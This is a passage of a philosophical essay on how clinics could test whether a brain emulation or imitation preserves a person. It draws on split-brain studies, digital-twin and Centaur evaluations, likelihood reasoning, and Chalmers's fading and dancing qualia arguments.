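In all of this work, researchers chose the successful test because they had some idea of what might be different. Sperry's group suspected that the corpus callosum carries information from one hemisphere to the other. If so, its loss would show when one hemisphere had the information and the other had to produce the answer. Ordinary conversation almost never creates that situation, so thousands of randomly chosen remarks could miss the change. A test that did create it exposed the change in TJ with thirty touches.

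Bechara and colleagues had less information to work from. They knew that E.V.R.'s life had gone wrong and that existing tests left out the uncertainty of real decisions, so they designed a game that included that uncertainty. Researchers disagree about why the patients lose the game, which shows that a test can detect a fault before anyone fully understands it.

Marder's group had the opposite problem from Sperry's, because any of dozens of properties might differ between two crabs. Temperature was a suitable test because it affects all of those properties. It is useful when a tester suspects a difference but doesn't know where it is, though it helps less in finding the cause.

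Theories have also misled researchers in this field. Neurologists in the early 1960s believed that the right hemisphere could not understand words, because damage to the left hemisphere often destroyed the ability to read or to follow speech. But Sperry's patients could pick out an object with the left hand after hearing a description such as "container for liquids". Bogen felt obliged to take his name off the first papers about language because they so strongly contradicted accepted opinion. More recently, the standard map of the corpus callosum led Bekir and colleagues to expect failures in BT that never appeared.

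A clinic that knew its scan had blurred the long fibres between the hemispheres could likewise send information to one side and ask for the answer from the other. If the clinic's model left out some of the neurons' chemistry, as Egan's narrator feared, the clinic could test the patient after a sleepless night or under a drug whose effects depend on that chemistry. Recordings from inside the emulation might suggest other weak points, but testers can test only for the kinds of change that somebody has thought of.

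### Changes that nobody has found

Researchers can describe a missed change only after they have found it. They could tell these same stories whether standard tests had missed three changes or three hundred, provided later tests had caught three. The eventual success in these cases is no reason to expect that somebody will find every hidden change. The cases also do not show that most brain changes escape the usual tests, because a fault that the first examination catches does not become a famous puzzle.

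Akelaitis's work is more informative in this respect because all of his patients had undergone a known operation. He tested more than two dozen of them and found no consistent fault. But that result concerns one kind of change, and the later discovery did not reveal all of the surgery's effects. LeDoux, Risse and colleagues note that early reports emphasised the lack of intellectual impairment in split-brain patients, and that in 1974 Zaidel and Sperry reported lasting short-term memory problems in ten of them.

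In each of these examples, scientists also had physical evidence that did not depend on the tests. Surgeons knew what they had cut, and Marder's group measured the conductances of individual neurons. That evidence gave them a reason to keep looking after the ordinary tests found nothing. A clinic with normal test results and no sign of damage might stop looking.

The clinic could better estimate what its battery misses by creating faults on purpose, as software engineers sometimes do to check their tests. Technicians could alter 100 copies of an emulation, mix them with unaltered copies and give them all to a tester who did not know which were which. If she identified 60 of the altered copies and wrongly rejected few of the others, the clinic would know that the battery had missed 40 known changes. However, if emulations have experiences, this would mean deliberately damaging minds to check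 a test. The result would also apply only to the kinds of damage the technicians had thought to create, and real faults in a replacement might be different.

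## Replacements trained to imitate the original

Engineers who cannot copy a brain part by part might adjust a device until it gives the answers the original gave. They ask it a recorded question, compare its answer with the original's, change its settings to reduce the difference, and move on to the next question. The teacher in Egan's story adjusts the jewel in much this way for decades. If such a device later answers one of those questions correctly, it may be because it works as the original did. But the engineers would have kept adjusting any device until it gave that answer, including one that works quite differently.

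### What a match is worth after fitting

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one explanation over another. When the device's answer matches the original's, the ratio is the chance of a match if the device works as the original did, divided by the chance of a match if it works differently but engineers have fitted it to the record. The tester multiplies her odds on the first explanation by this ratio.

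If the original gives the same answer 95 per cent of the time when asked a question twice, a faithful device should match his record about 95 per cent of the time. If engineers have trained a different device to match it equally often, the likelihood ratio for each match is 0.95/0.95, or 1, so even three hundred matches would not change the tester's odds. The earlier calculations for random testing assumed that a changed patient would fail whenever a question involved the change. Training on his record removes those failures from the recorded questions, but they may remain on any others.

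A device that has in effect memorised the record can score higher than the original would, because it would match all 300 answers, including the ones he would have given differently on another day. A faithful device with a 95% chance of matching each answer has a chance of only 0.95³⁰⁰, or about one in five million, of matching them all, so a perfect score would be strong evidence of memorising.

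The clinic can make its tests more informative by withholding part of the record from the engineers. Suppose a faithful device would match 95 per cent of the withheld answers, while a device that was fitted to the rest of the record but works differently would match only 85 per cent. Each match then multiplies the odds that the device is faithful by 0.95/0.85, about 1.12, and each mismatch multiplies them by 0.05/0.15, or one third. The odds rise about 160-fold if the device matches 95 answers out of 100, and fall more than a thousandfold if it matches 85.

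The 85 per cent is a guess, and the ratio depends heavily on it. If the withheld questions closely resemble the practised ones, a device that has learned only the patterns they share will also match the original's answers, and the ratio will fall back towards one.

The questions also have to stay withheld. Suppose the clinic releases any device that matches at least 92 of the 100 answers. A faithful device would pass about 94 per cent of the time, and one that really matches 85 per cent would pass 2.7 per cent of the time. But if the engineers build fifty devices of the second kind, try them all on the same questions and release whichever passes, at least one will pass about three times in four. Choosing among the fifty in this way has nearly the same effect as adjusting a device to fit the withheld answers.

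### Psychologists, philosophers and software

In 2012 Martine Rothblatt announced the Terasem Mind Uploading Experiment, which was to run for decades. Participants store digital records of themselves in a database called a mindfile, and personality software uses it to speak as they would. Expert psychologists review a person's recorded interactions, interview the software, and judge whether they find comparable consciousness in both. The hypothesis is that a person's consciousness is already present in the information in the mindfile.

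This design gives the psychologists a weak test. The software's makers want it to agree with the person's records, so agreement is likely whether or not the software is conscious. Participants could strengthen the test by withholding a random tenth of their records. The psychologists could then describe a situation from that tenth, ask the software how it would respond, and compare its reply with what the person did. A match would be evidence that the software had captured some of the person's character, but much weaker evidence about his consciousness.

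In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser did use new questions. They started with GPT-3, an early language model, which is a program that learns from a great deal of text to predict how a passage continues. They trained it further, or fine-tuned it, on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Then they asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions, and collected four of the model's answers to each without picking out the best.

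Judges tried to pick Dennett's answer out of the five, so guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. Twenty-five experts on his work were right 51 per cent of the time, though the researchers had predicted 80 per cent. On two of the questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's own.

The experts did far better than chance, so the imitation was detectable. The test was also easier for the model than Turing's, because the judges only read finished answers and could not ask follow-up questions. But nobody had measured anything in Dennett's brain, and experts on his work still picked the wrong answer about half the time. A clinic whose device did as well on ten questions would therefore have little reason to think it had copied a mind.

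### Digital twins

Researchers now build imitations of ordinary people in large numbers and call them digital twins. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used an automated voice interviewer to interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also took the General Social Survey, which asks about politics, religion, family and work, along with a personality test and some economic games. Two weeks later they answered everything again. The researchers gave a language model what a participant had said and used it to predict that person's other answers, which they had withheld.

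The first version of the study reported an accuracy of 85 per cent on the survey. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this figure was the simulations' accuracy divided by the participants' own consistency over the two weeks, not the share of answers that matched. A rewritten version, using the newer model Claude Opus 5.5, gives the raw figures. The last column below divides each of them by the participants' consistency.

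| Source of the predicted answer | Answers matched | Scaled by consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| The sample's most common answer, for everybody | 59.3% | 75% |
| Model given demographic details only | 60.4% | 76% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Model given the interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

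Scaling makes every method look better. Someone who knew nothing about the participants and always gave the most common answer would score 75 per cent. The best simulation in the table closes about two thirds of the gap between that score and the participants' own consistency. A simulation could also score 100 per cent without being a perfect copy. If it always gave a person's most likely answer, it could agree with him more often than he agrees with himself, just as the device that always took tea scored higher.

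The simulations did capture something about individuals. Given the interview and survey answers, the model agreed with the person it was imitating 73 per cent of the time and with a simulation that had no information about anyone 64 per cent of the time. Given only demographic details, it agreed with the person 61 per cent of the time and with the no-information simulation 75 per cent of the time.

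But the survey does not reliably detect missing information. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80 per cent of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent, or three to four answers out of 150. That difference is measurable across a thousand people, but in one patient it would be indistinguishable from the normal variation in his score. The interviews also stated the answers to about one in ten survey questions and gave a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten, even though the researchers had removed questions that overlapped with the interview. A match on one of those questions may show only that the model made good use of the transcript.

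In the games, which people played for real money, giving the simulations more information about a person did not make them more accurate. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations' choices were off by an average of 0.27 with demographic details and 0.29 with the interview and survey answers. Using the average choice as the prediction for everybody would have been off by 0.28, and the participants differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. People may not reveal in an interview how they behave when money is at stake. E.V.R.'s examiners had a similar difficulty because he could discuss decisions sensibly and still make them badly.

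Another group of twins did much worse on unfamiliar material. Researchers had built them from 2,058 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that the twins were 72 per cent accurate in an early test, or 88 per cent when scaled, but that test did not compare them with simulations that lacked the personal answers. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, inviting the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes in all.

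| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy here measures how close the twin's answer is to the person's. If a person chooses 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin chooses 6, the twin scores 0.833, so a twin that stays near the middle can score well without any information about the person. Giving the twin five hundred of the person's answers added almost nothing to accuracy. It did raise the correlation, which measures whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did so too. But a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation between people.

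The newer model may explain part of the difference between the two studies. The questions may also matter, because the General Social Survey covers much the same ground as a life-story interview, while Peng and colleagues asked about topics such as hiring algorithms and luxury goods. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) likewise found that models taking personality tests often gave scores close to those of people in general. Their average error was low, but only a few combinations of model and trait gave clear evidence that the model had captured the individual.

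All these studies compare recorded answers. *Identity from the Outside* points out that nobody who knew the participants intimately judged Park's simulations, and that nobody followed the simulations over time. Having a wife talk to a simulation of her husband for a month would be a harder test than any of these.

### Centaur without its instructions

Centaur is the best-known imitation of people in general. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built it by fine-tuning the language model Llama on more than ten million choices that some 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. They withheld a tenth of the participants' data from training. Centaur predicted these participants' choices better than specialised psychological models did in all but one of the experiments compared. It typically assigned a probability of about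 64 per cent to the option a person chose, compared with 57 per cent for the specialised models.

The withheld participants had done the same experiments as the others, so Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on experiments that were missing from its training data. The first changed a familiar story about spaceships to be about magic carpets. The second offered three options, where similar games in the training data had offered two. The third tested logical reasoning, which the researchers had left out of the training data entirely. Centaur predicted people's choices better than the original Llama in all three. These tests are better evidence than the withheld participants because each differed more from the training data than the one before.

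A model trained to match human behaviour can still do so by relying on patterns that have little to do with the task. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) altered the text that Centaur received in the four tasks on which it did best. In one of these tasks, people decide which trees to plant in two gardens, and the text gives the instructions, followed by an account of each round and the key the participant pressed. Liu and Ding deleted the instructions, replaced them with an order to always choose the letter J, or deleted everything except the key presses.

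Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks without instructions. It did so again after the order to choose J, although a system that obeyed the order would have predicted the participants badly. Given only the key presses, Centaur beat the models on two tasks. People tend to repeat or alternate their choices, and a program can use these habits to predict choices without any information about trees or gardens. An earlier critique, *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, had removed only the crucial information from the instructions, so Centaur might have worked out the task from what remained.

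Centaur's task is to predict the participant's next choice, and the text still showed participants pressing other keys despite the misleading order. A person asked to predict the next key would also have concluded that they were ignoring the order, so this result is less damaging than it first appears. A fairer test would give real participants the same order and compare their behaviour with Centaur's predictions. The result for the key presses alone is harder to explain away, because it shows that a model can get much of a good score without understanding the task. Centaur still did best on the unaltered text, so the instructions and the account of each round helped somewhat.

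Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who took no part in either study, told Live Science that Liu and Ding had not refuted the broader programme, since they had tested only four tasks, but had done enough to "shift the burden of proof" (*Can AI really simulate human thinking?*). Centaur's makers had not answered Live Science's request for a response when it published the article.

Other critics, including Jeffery Bowers and his colleagues, report that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's (University of Bristol, *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*). O'Grady (2025), in a news report for *Science*, describes complaints that it recalled too many digits and gave superhuman reaction times. These differences suggest that Centaur does not reach its answers as people do.

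A system can also reproduce a pattern of choices that usually shows which procedure produced it. In the game with the spaceships, some people simply repeat a choice that has just paid off, while others consider which ship usually goes to which planet. When Centaur made its own choices, it produced the same mixture. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) accepts that the patterns correspond but objects that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for using the links between ships and planets to evaluate the first choice. Training might have produced such a mechanism without anyone designing it, and the pattern of choices cannot show whether it did.

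*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects more generally that Centaur could probably model any data with some statistical regularity, whether or not they came from people. If engineers could have fitted Centaur to almost any data, its match with human choices is weak evidence of how it works inside.

Fitting the replacement to finer measurements as well would not solve the problem. Richardson and colleagues cite work in which researchers fine-tuned a model on measures of how people go about a task. The model came closer to people on the tasks used in training but improved little on new ones. A clinic could therefore use reaction times as evidence only if its engineers had not fitted the device to them.

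### The gaming problem

The philosophers Jonathan Birch and Kristin Andrews raise the same difficulty about signs of feeling. When an injured animal guards its wound, this is some evidence of pain, partly because the animal did not learn the behaviour from human accounts of pain. A language model has learned from an enormous number of such accounts. It can produce a moving description of pain whether or not it feels any, so the description is much weaker evidence. Birch and Andrews call this the gaming problem. Training on human text is enough to cause it, even without any intention to deceive.

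People's tendency to see language models as more human-like than they are makes the problem worse. Shanahan (2022) warns in *Talking About Large Language Models* that this tendency grows as the models get better at mimicking human language. A psychologist in the Terasem experiment would have to resist it while talking to software built to sound like someone she had just been studying.

None of this is evidence that an imitation has no feelings. A likelihood ratio of one does not change the odds, and anyone who had other reasons to think the system conscious still has those reasons.

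One remedy is to keep a machine from learning what people say about their inner lives, as the philosopher Susan Schneider's proposed consciousness tests would do. This isn't possible for a replacement with a patient's memories, because those memories already include such talk.

### Emulations built from a scan

The problem is less serious for an emulation built from the structure of a brain. Suppose such an emulation recognises the patient's daughter and finishes a family joke. This is very strong evidence that the copy is not badly wrong, because nobody adjusted it to do these things and most badly wrong copies would probably not manage a coherent sentence. The same joke from a twin trained on the patient's messages would be poor evidence, since the joke may well be in the messages.

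The ratio is large only when the alternative is a bad copy. An emulation with a small hidden change would very probably finish the joke too, so this evidence barely helps distinguish it from a faithful one.

An emulation that says its back hurts is using words learned from other people, but so was the original when he said it. The emulation uses them because it copies the mechanisms that led him to use them, and nobody selected those mechanisms for their effect on a judge. The gaming problem therefore applies to a faithful emulation hardly more than it applied to him. Someone who believes that only living tissue can be conscious will still discount what the emulation says, but for a different reason, which would apply even to a perfect copy.

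In practice, a scan would leave out many things, and engineers would have to fill the gaps. Even the model of the crab's stomach circuit needed 24 fitted numbers to cope with warming, and a human brain would involve vastly more unknown settings. The engineers could fit these settings to recordings of single neurons or small circuits. A match between the emulation's conversation and the patient's would then keep most of its weight as evidence, because conversation played no part in the fitting. The match would lose much of that weight if the engineers kept changing the settings until the emulation talked like him, or scrapped forty-nine emulations and released the fiftieth because it did.

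A family would therefore want to know how the engineers chose the settings as well as how the emulation scored. The clinic could finalise every setting before the first conversation and let the relatives ask their own questions. If the conversation went badly and the engineers adjusted the emulation, the relatives would need new questions to test it, because the engineers would have used the old ones to fit it.

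## Whether the replaced person would notice

A patient's relatives could ask him whether he feels any different. He knows things about himself that no examiner would think to ask about. If coffee now tastes of metal, he can say so, even though the tests include no question about coffee.

The person's answer is still behaviour, and the replacement produces it. To report a change in the taste of coffee, he has to taste it, remember how it used to taste, compare the two and say what he finds. The operation may have altered any of these abilities.

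| What the operation altered | What he says about his coffee |
|---|---|
| Taste only | "It tastes different." |
| Taste, and his memory of the taste in the same way | "It tastes the same." |
| Only his memory of the taste | "It tastes different." |

He can therefore miss a real change, or blame the coffee when it is his memory that has changed.

The strength of the patient's answer as evidence depends on how often changed people notice. Suppose half of changed patients would notice, and one unchanged patient in ten would complain anyway, perhaps because he expects brain surgery to make him feel strange. A complaint then multiplies the odds that he has changed by five (0.5/0.1), while "I feel the same" multiplies the odds that he is unchanged by only 1.8 (0.9/0.5). If only one changed patient in ten would notice, the clinic learns nothing from either answer.

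### Patients who deny a loss

Some people with brain damage fail to notice major changes in themselves. In 1914 the neurologist Joseph Babinski coined the word anosognosia for patients who were paralysed on one side and did not know it. When a doctor asks such a patient to lift the paralysed arm, he may insist that he just did, or say that the arm is tired. In Anton's syndrome, damage to the visual areas on both sides of the brain leaves a person blind, but he maintains that he can see. He may describe a room he has never seen, and if he walks into furniture, he may say the lighting is poor.

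People who go blind through damage to their eyes usually know it, but people with Anton's syndrome, who are blind because of brain damage, don't realise they can't see. The location of the damage therefore seems to matter, and a replacement that lost an ability could also lose the means of noticing the loss. But a doctor can expose Anton's syndrome by holding up some fingers and asking how many there are, so an ordinary vision test is much better evidence here than the patient's opinion of his own sight.

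### Defending a choice one did not make

Healthy people can fail to notice when a choice they made moments earlier is switched. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of faces and asked which they found more attractive. The experimenter then showed them the chosen face again and asked why they had picked it. On some trials, he secretly showed them the rejected face instead. Participants often failed to notice, and gave reasons for a choice they had not made. The researchers called this choice blindness.

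Some participants might have noticed the switch and been too polite to mention it. The lead researcher, Petter Johansson, told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards had confirmed the effect was real. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* reports that many people still miss the switch when researchers account for attention, interest in the task and social pressure.

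*Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010) reports a version with jam and tea. People chose between two samples, the experimenters switched the contents of the containers, and people then tried their supposed choice again and explained it. Participants detected no more than a third of the switches. Even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, or the teas smelled of mango and Pernod, they detected no more than half.

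A patient whose tastes had reversed might likewise give excellent reasons for preferring what he used to dislike. If he had a one in three chance of noticing the change on each occasion, and the occasions were independent, he would have about an 87 per cent chance of noticing it within five occasions. But once he had accepted the new preference as his own, he might have nothing to notice on later occasions.

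These experiments switched the jam but did not alter the taster. A replaced patient could be less able to notice a change, because the operation may also have altered the memory and judgement he relies on. But few people have strong feelings about a jam they tasted a minute ago. A man who found that he no longer liked his daughter would have many years of memories that conflicted with the feeling, so he would be much more likely to notice.

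### A voice that says all is well

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), the philosopher John Searle imagined a patient whose experience fades while his behaviour stays the same. Doctors gradually replace the patient's failing brain with silicon chips, and his sight begins to fade. They hold up a red object and ask what he sees. He wants to cry out that he is going blind, but he hears his own voice say, outside his control, that he sees a red object. Eventually his experience disappears entirely, and nobody else can tell.

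Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, quotes this passage and answers that the patient could not have such thoughts. If each chip does exactly what the old neurons did, the remaining neurons receive the same signals and respond as before. Amazement and the wish to cry out would be new mental states, so they could not occur unless the mind can change without any change in how the brain functions. Egan's narrator could be horrified while his body carried on without him only because he was a second device with thoughts of its own.

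The answer works only if the chips are functional duplicates of the neurons. Searle also considered chips that would slowly paralyse the patient, but Chalmers sets them aside because they would not duplicate what the neurons did. With imperfect chips, a patient might well have new thoughts about his fading sight, and might be able to voice some of them.

### Fading experience

Searle's patient knows that his experience is fading, but Chalmers thinks that if experience did fade in a functional duplicate, the patient would not know. He uses this to argue that experience would not fade at all. This is called the fading qualia argument, where "qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red.

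1. Suppose that a silicon duplicate of a person's brain, called Robot, has no experience.
2. Engineers could turn the person into Robot by replacing one neuron at a time, without ever changing how the parts influence one another.
3. Somewhere along the way, experience must either vanish suddenly or fade.
4. If it vanished suddenly, replacing one neuron, or even a few molecules, could wipe out a whole field of vivid experience. No known fundamental law of nature has such a break in it, and any particular place for the break would be arbitrary.
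5. If it faded, somebody halfway along would have faint experiences and believe that they were vivid.
6. It is very implausible that a conscious, rational person could be so wrong about his own experience.
7. Robot therefore probably has experience after all.

Chalmers imagines Joe, who is halfway through having his neurons replaced by chips, at a basketball game. The original person would see bright red and yellow uniforms, but Joe sees tepid pink and murky brown. He hears the crowd as a distant rumble but still complains about the noise. He can still sort the uniforms by shade because his chips process light as the neurons did.

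Experience also fades when people fall asleep, but their abilities fade with it, while Joe's stay intact, and a drowsy person does not usually believe that he is wide awake.

The argument resembles the puzzle of the heap. Removing one grain of sand from a heap never seems to stop it being a heap, so a single grain should be a heap too. Chalmers denies that his argument works this way. He allows that experience might fade by degrees, and rejects the intermediate cases for the separate reason given in step 6.

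Anton's syndrome seems to contradict that step, since patients believe they are having visual experiences when they probably have none. Chalmers replies that these patients form beliefs in a disordered way, whereas Joe reasons as well as the original did. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, describes Ned Block's objection that whatever Joe uses to judge his own experience gives the wrong answer every time, which looks like a disorder. Chalmers can call Joe healthy only by assuming that every disorder changes how the parts of the brain work together, which is the very point his opponents dispute. Mogensen thinks someone may yet repair the argument, because there is something bizarre about Joe's case.

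The support for step 6 is also weaker than it looks. Everyone whose judgements about experience have seemed reliable so far had an ordinary brain, and the evidence that they judged correctly comes largely from what they said and did. It is unclear how far this evidence supports a claim about people whose brains are partly silicon.

Mogensen has a different objection, which does not depend on denying that conscious people judge their experience well. He compares Joe to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose metal is gradually replaced with gold. At some point it is no longer definite that the statue is a bronze of Aristotle, but nobody would say that it has become a bronze of somebody else. Suppose that experience requires a certain pattern of activity in a brain. Halfway through the replacement, it may be indefinite whether Joe's mixture of neurons and chips is a brain. It would then be indefinite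 whether he has the original's vivid experience, but he would never definitely have a faded one. Joe would therefore never be both definitely conscious and definitely wrong about his experience.

This objection also needs Mogensen's assumption that the parts of an experience are conscious only because they belong to the whole. If sight and hearing were each conscious independently, and the engineers replaced all the neurons for vision first, Joe would be left with his hearing and no visual experience, and he would not know it. Some neuroscientists instead think that local activity at the back of the brain is enough for visual experience. But such activity need not be available for a person to report, so their theory gives another reason to doubt step 6. Mogensen regards his own assumptions as plausible but controversial.

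### Dancing experience

Even if a silicon duplicate has experience, it might see blue where the original saw red. The fading argument cannot rule this out, because someone halfway between them could see as many shades as either of them, and just as vividly. Chalmers therefore offers another argument, about dancing qualia.

1. Suppose that a person's silicon duplicate sees blue where he sees red.
2. Divide the replacement into ten stages. Ten changes that are each too small to notice cannot lead from red to blue, so at least one stage makes a noticeable difference.
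3. Install the chips for that stage beside the neurons they would replace, with a switch between them.
4. While the person looks at an apple, flip the switch back and forth. The apple changes from red to blue and back, but he notices nothing, because both circuits do the same work.
5. It is extremely implausible that a rational person who was paying attention could miss such a change.
6. The duplicate therefore probably sees red, as the original did.

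Chalmers keeps the stages small because, if the switch replaced half the brain, someone could say that it had created a new person, who would have no reason to notice a change. The small stages leave a gap in the argument, since a very slight shift, from dark red to a slightly darker red, could happen in ten steps too small to notice. Chalmers considers a difference this small possible but uninteresting.

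He adds that nobody needs to run the experiment, because we already know the result. The subject would report that the apple had stayed red, and would become more convinced that experience depends on function. Chalmers expects this evidence to be hard to dispute. But the subject would say the same thing if the colours had danced, so his report has a likelihood ratio of one and the argument depends entirely on step 5.

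In the blog post *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, Schwitzgebel (2010) denied that step 5 is obvious. He sees nothing absurd in supposing that introspection would miss a real difference in experience if the signals that reach the front of the brain are exactly the same after the switch. A reader replied in defence of Chalmers, who had claimed only that dancing qualia were unlikely, not that they were contradictory.

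### Changed experience and the experience of change

In *Let's Dance!*, van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998) raise the more radical objection that Chalmers confuses a change of experience with an experience of change. They call the subject Bob and suppose that the switch replaces his visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight, with a silicon one. As CarboBob, with his own cortex connected, he sees a red apple; as SiliBob, with the silicon cortex connected, he sees a blue apple.

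SiliBob can notice the difference only if he remembers that the apple was red. But remembering a colour probably uses some of the same circuits as seeing it, and those circuits are now silicon. So he will remember the apple as blue and think it was always that colour. The same thing happens to the patient whose taste for coffee and memory of coffee change together.

In another version, a machine destroys Bob's whole brain and instantly builds a silicon one in its place. The silicon brain would have the same experiences even if Bob had never existed, so it cannot be comparing them with the red he saw. Van Heuveln and his co-authors agree that it would be very implausible for someone to fail to notice colours changing before his eyes, but they argue that nobody in the experiment is in that position.

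One way to defend Chalmers is to take memory out of the case. Hawthorne's paper *Direct Reference and Dancing Qualia* describes people who learn that only the right side of their field of experience will dance. Suppose the chips replace only the circuits for the right half of Bob's view. If silicon gives blue where neurons give red, he should see a red apple as half red and half blue. He can notice that without remembering anything, yet he will say that the apple is red all over. He is as wrong about his present experience as Joe was, and the memory objection does not explain how.

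This defence brings the dispute back to step 6 of the fading argument, which Block is willing to reject. It also fits a change in Chalmers's view. In the 1995 paper he thought the dancing argument was stronger, but according to Mogensen he now prefers the fading argument.

All of these philosophers expect a functional duplicate to say that nothing has changed, and they disagree only about whether the duplicate would be right. In his later essay on uploading, Chalmers predicts that friends and relatives with partly replaced brains will convince most people that uploading preserves consciousness. He may be right, but people would be just as convinced if his theory were false, as long as the replacement parts functioned as the originals did.

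### Replacing one part and asking

In her 2019 book *Artificial You*, Susan Schneider proposed using gradual replacement as a real test. In her chip test, surgeons temporarily suppress one small region of a patient's brain and let a chip do that region's work. The patient then looks inward and says whether any part of his experience has gone. If he reports a loss, they stop; otherwise they continue with another region. The technology passes if they replace the whole brain and he never finds a loss.

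Schneider accepts that a single failure might be the engineers' fault, so only a long run of failures would be evidence against silicon itself. Someone might also build a chip that falsely signals to the rest of the brain that all is well, but she thinks this would be difficult and unlikely.

Susan Schneider would not believe a patient with a completely silicon brain who said he was still conscious, because he might say so without having any experience. But she does trust a patient who has had only one small part of his brain replaced. Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, argue that these positions are inconsistent.

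Udell and Schwitzgebel imagine a simple brain in which introspection works by one region sending queries to the others. Surgeons replace the region responsible for thirst with a chip. If the chip is well made, it sends back the same reply that the neurons would have sent, so the patient concludes, after careful attention, that he still feels thirsty. He would reach this conclusion whether or not the chip supports any feeling of thirst, even if nobody designed it to deceive him. Udell and Schwitzgebel admit that this account of introspection is oversimplified, but they argue that a more realistic one would lead to the same result, as long as the chips perform the functions of the regions they replace.

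Schneider could reply that her chips will not be perfect duplicates, since she expects silicon and neurons to differ at a fine enough scale. But the patient will still report no loss as long as the chip sends the rest of the brain the same signals the neurons did, however much it differs from them inside.

Udell and Schwitzgebel call this an audience problem. The test is unnecessary for people who already believe that silicon can support experience, and those who doubt it have little reason to trust a patient who is partly silicon. Replacing the brain gradually does not solve the problem, because people sometimes fall into error more easily by small steps. It would help if any loss came early, while most of the brain was still original, and were of a kind the patient would notice through introspection, but Udell and Schwitzgebel see no good reason to assume either.

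The chip test could still expose a faulty chip. If it sent weak or garbled signals, the patient might report a gap in his vision or a dull taste. His memory and judgement would still depend mostly on his own neurons, and the surgeons could switch the chip off again. They could keep this advantage for longer if the regions he uses to remember and to judge his own state were replaced last, but by the end he would be relying on chips for those tasks too.

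A clinic could also hide the switch from the patient. A technician would toss a coin before each of twenty trials to decide whether the chip or the neurons are working, and the patient would guess which. By luck alone, he would get fifteen or more right only about 2 per cent of the time, so a score that high would be good evidence that the chip changes something. A lower score would not prove that the chip changes nothing, because a patient who could tell the difference 60 per cent of the time would reach fifteen only about one time in eight.

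Udell and Schwitzgebel suggest another modest use. A computer model of a whole brain might behave correctly while processing information differently, for example by passing signals forwards with little of the feedback found in brains. Chips that have to work with the surrounding neurons at every stage may reveal such a difference, which would matter to anyone who thinks that experience depends on that level of organisation. The patient's reports would then help to check how his brain works, but they would not settle doubts about silicon that rest on other grounds.

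Schneider's other proposal, the AI Consciousness Test she developed with Edwin Turner, is for machines that are not copies of anyone. The testers keep a machine away from the internet and from most information about consciousness, then ask it about topics such as life after death and whether it could survive having its program deleted. If it handles these ideas easily without having learned them from people, they conclude that it is drawing on its own experience.

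The machine needs to know enough to understand the questions but not enough to copy human answers, and it is unclear how much that is. Udell and Schwitzgebel find the same audience problem here. If the machine has learned that deletion is like death and that death is sad, it might say that deletion would make it sad just by linking the words. Anyone who already suspected that the machine could talk about feelings without having them would still suspect this after hearing its answer.

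### Two brains in step

In Daniel Dennett's 1978 story *Where Am I?*, the narrator has a switch like the one in the dancing argument. Surgeons have removed his brain and keep it alive in a vat, with radio links to his body. Technicians have built a computer duplicate that receives the same signals from his body and runs in step with the brain. The switch determines which of the two controls his body. He flips it back and forth and notices no difference.

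At the end of the story, he flips the switch in front of an audience, and the speaker who takes over is overjoyed to be back. The brain and the computer had drifted slightly out of sync about two weeks earlier. Since then, the one not in control had felt the body say and do things it never intended, and couldn't tell anybody.

While the original brain and its replacement matched, neither had anything to notice, because each intended the body's every movement. Once they diverged, the one without control knew that something was badly wrong, but the one in control did not, because the body still obeyed it. Anyone who asked the narrator during those two weeks whether he felt different would have heard only from the one in control. The technicians could have found the divergence by comparing the two sets of signals, as the hospital does in Egan's story, but only while the original brain was still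 working.

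## From matching behaviour to the presence of experience

Suppose the clinic's tests show that the patient will always say and do what he would have without the operation. His family may still wonder whether he experiences anything. He says he does, but a replacement that behaved the same way but had no experience would say so too.

People know some of their own thoughts and feelings directly, but they learn about everyone else's by observing them. The problem of other minds is the question of how anyone can then know that others have minds at all. Better instruments would not solve it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* quotes A. J. Ayer's remark that "telepathy is no better than the telephone". If the patient's wife came to share his toothache through telepathy, the ache she felt would be her own, and she would still have to infer that he had one.

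A wife may wonder whether her husband is angry or only tired, but she doesn't usually wonder whether he has any feelings. This doubt mostly troubles philosophers. Once a device has replaced his brain, she has a practical reason to take the doubt seriously.

### Reasoning from one's own case

In 1865 John Stuart Mill gave two reasons for thinking that other people have feelings. They have bodies like his, and he knew that his own feelings depended on having such a body. They also behave in the ways that feelings made him behave. A replaced patient still behaves in these ways. If he has only one small implant, his body is also nearly unchanged, but an emulation in a computer has no living brain.

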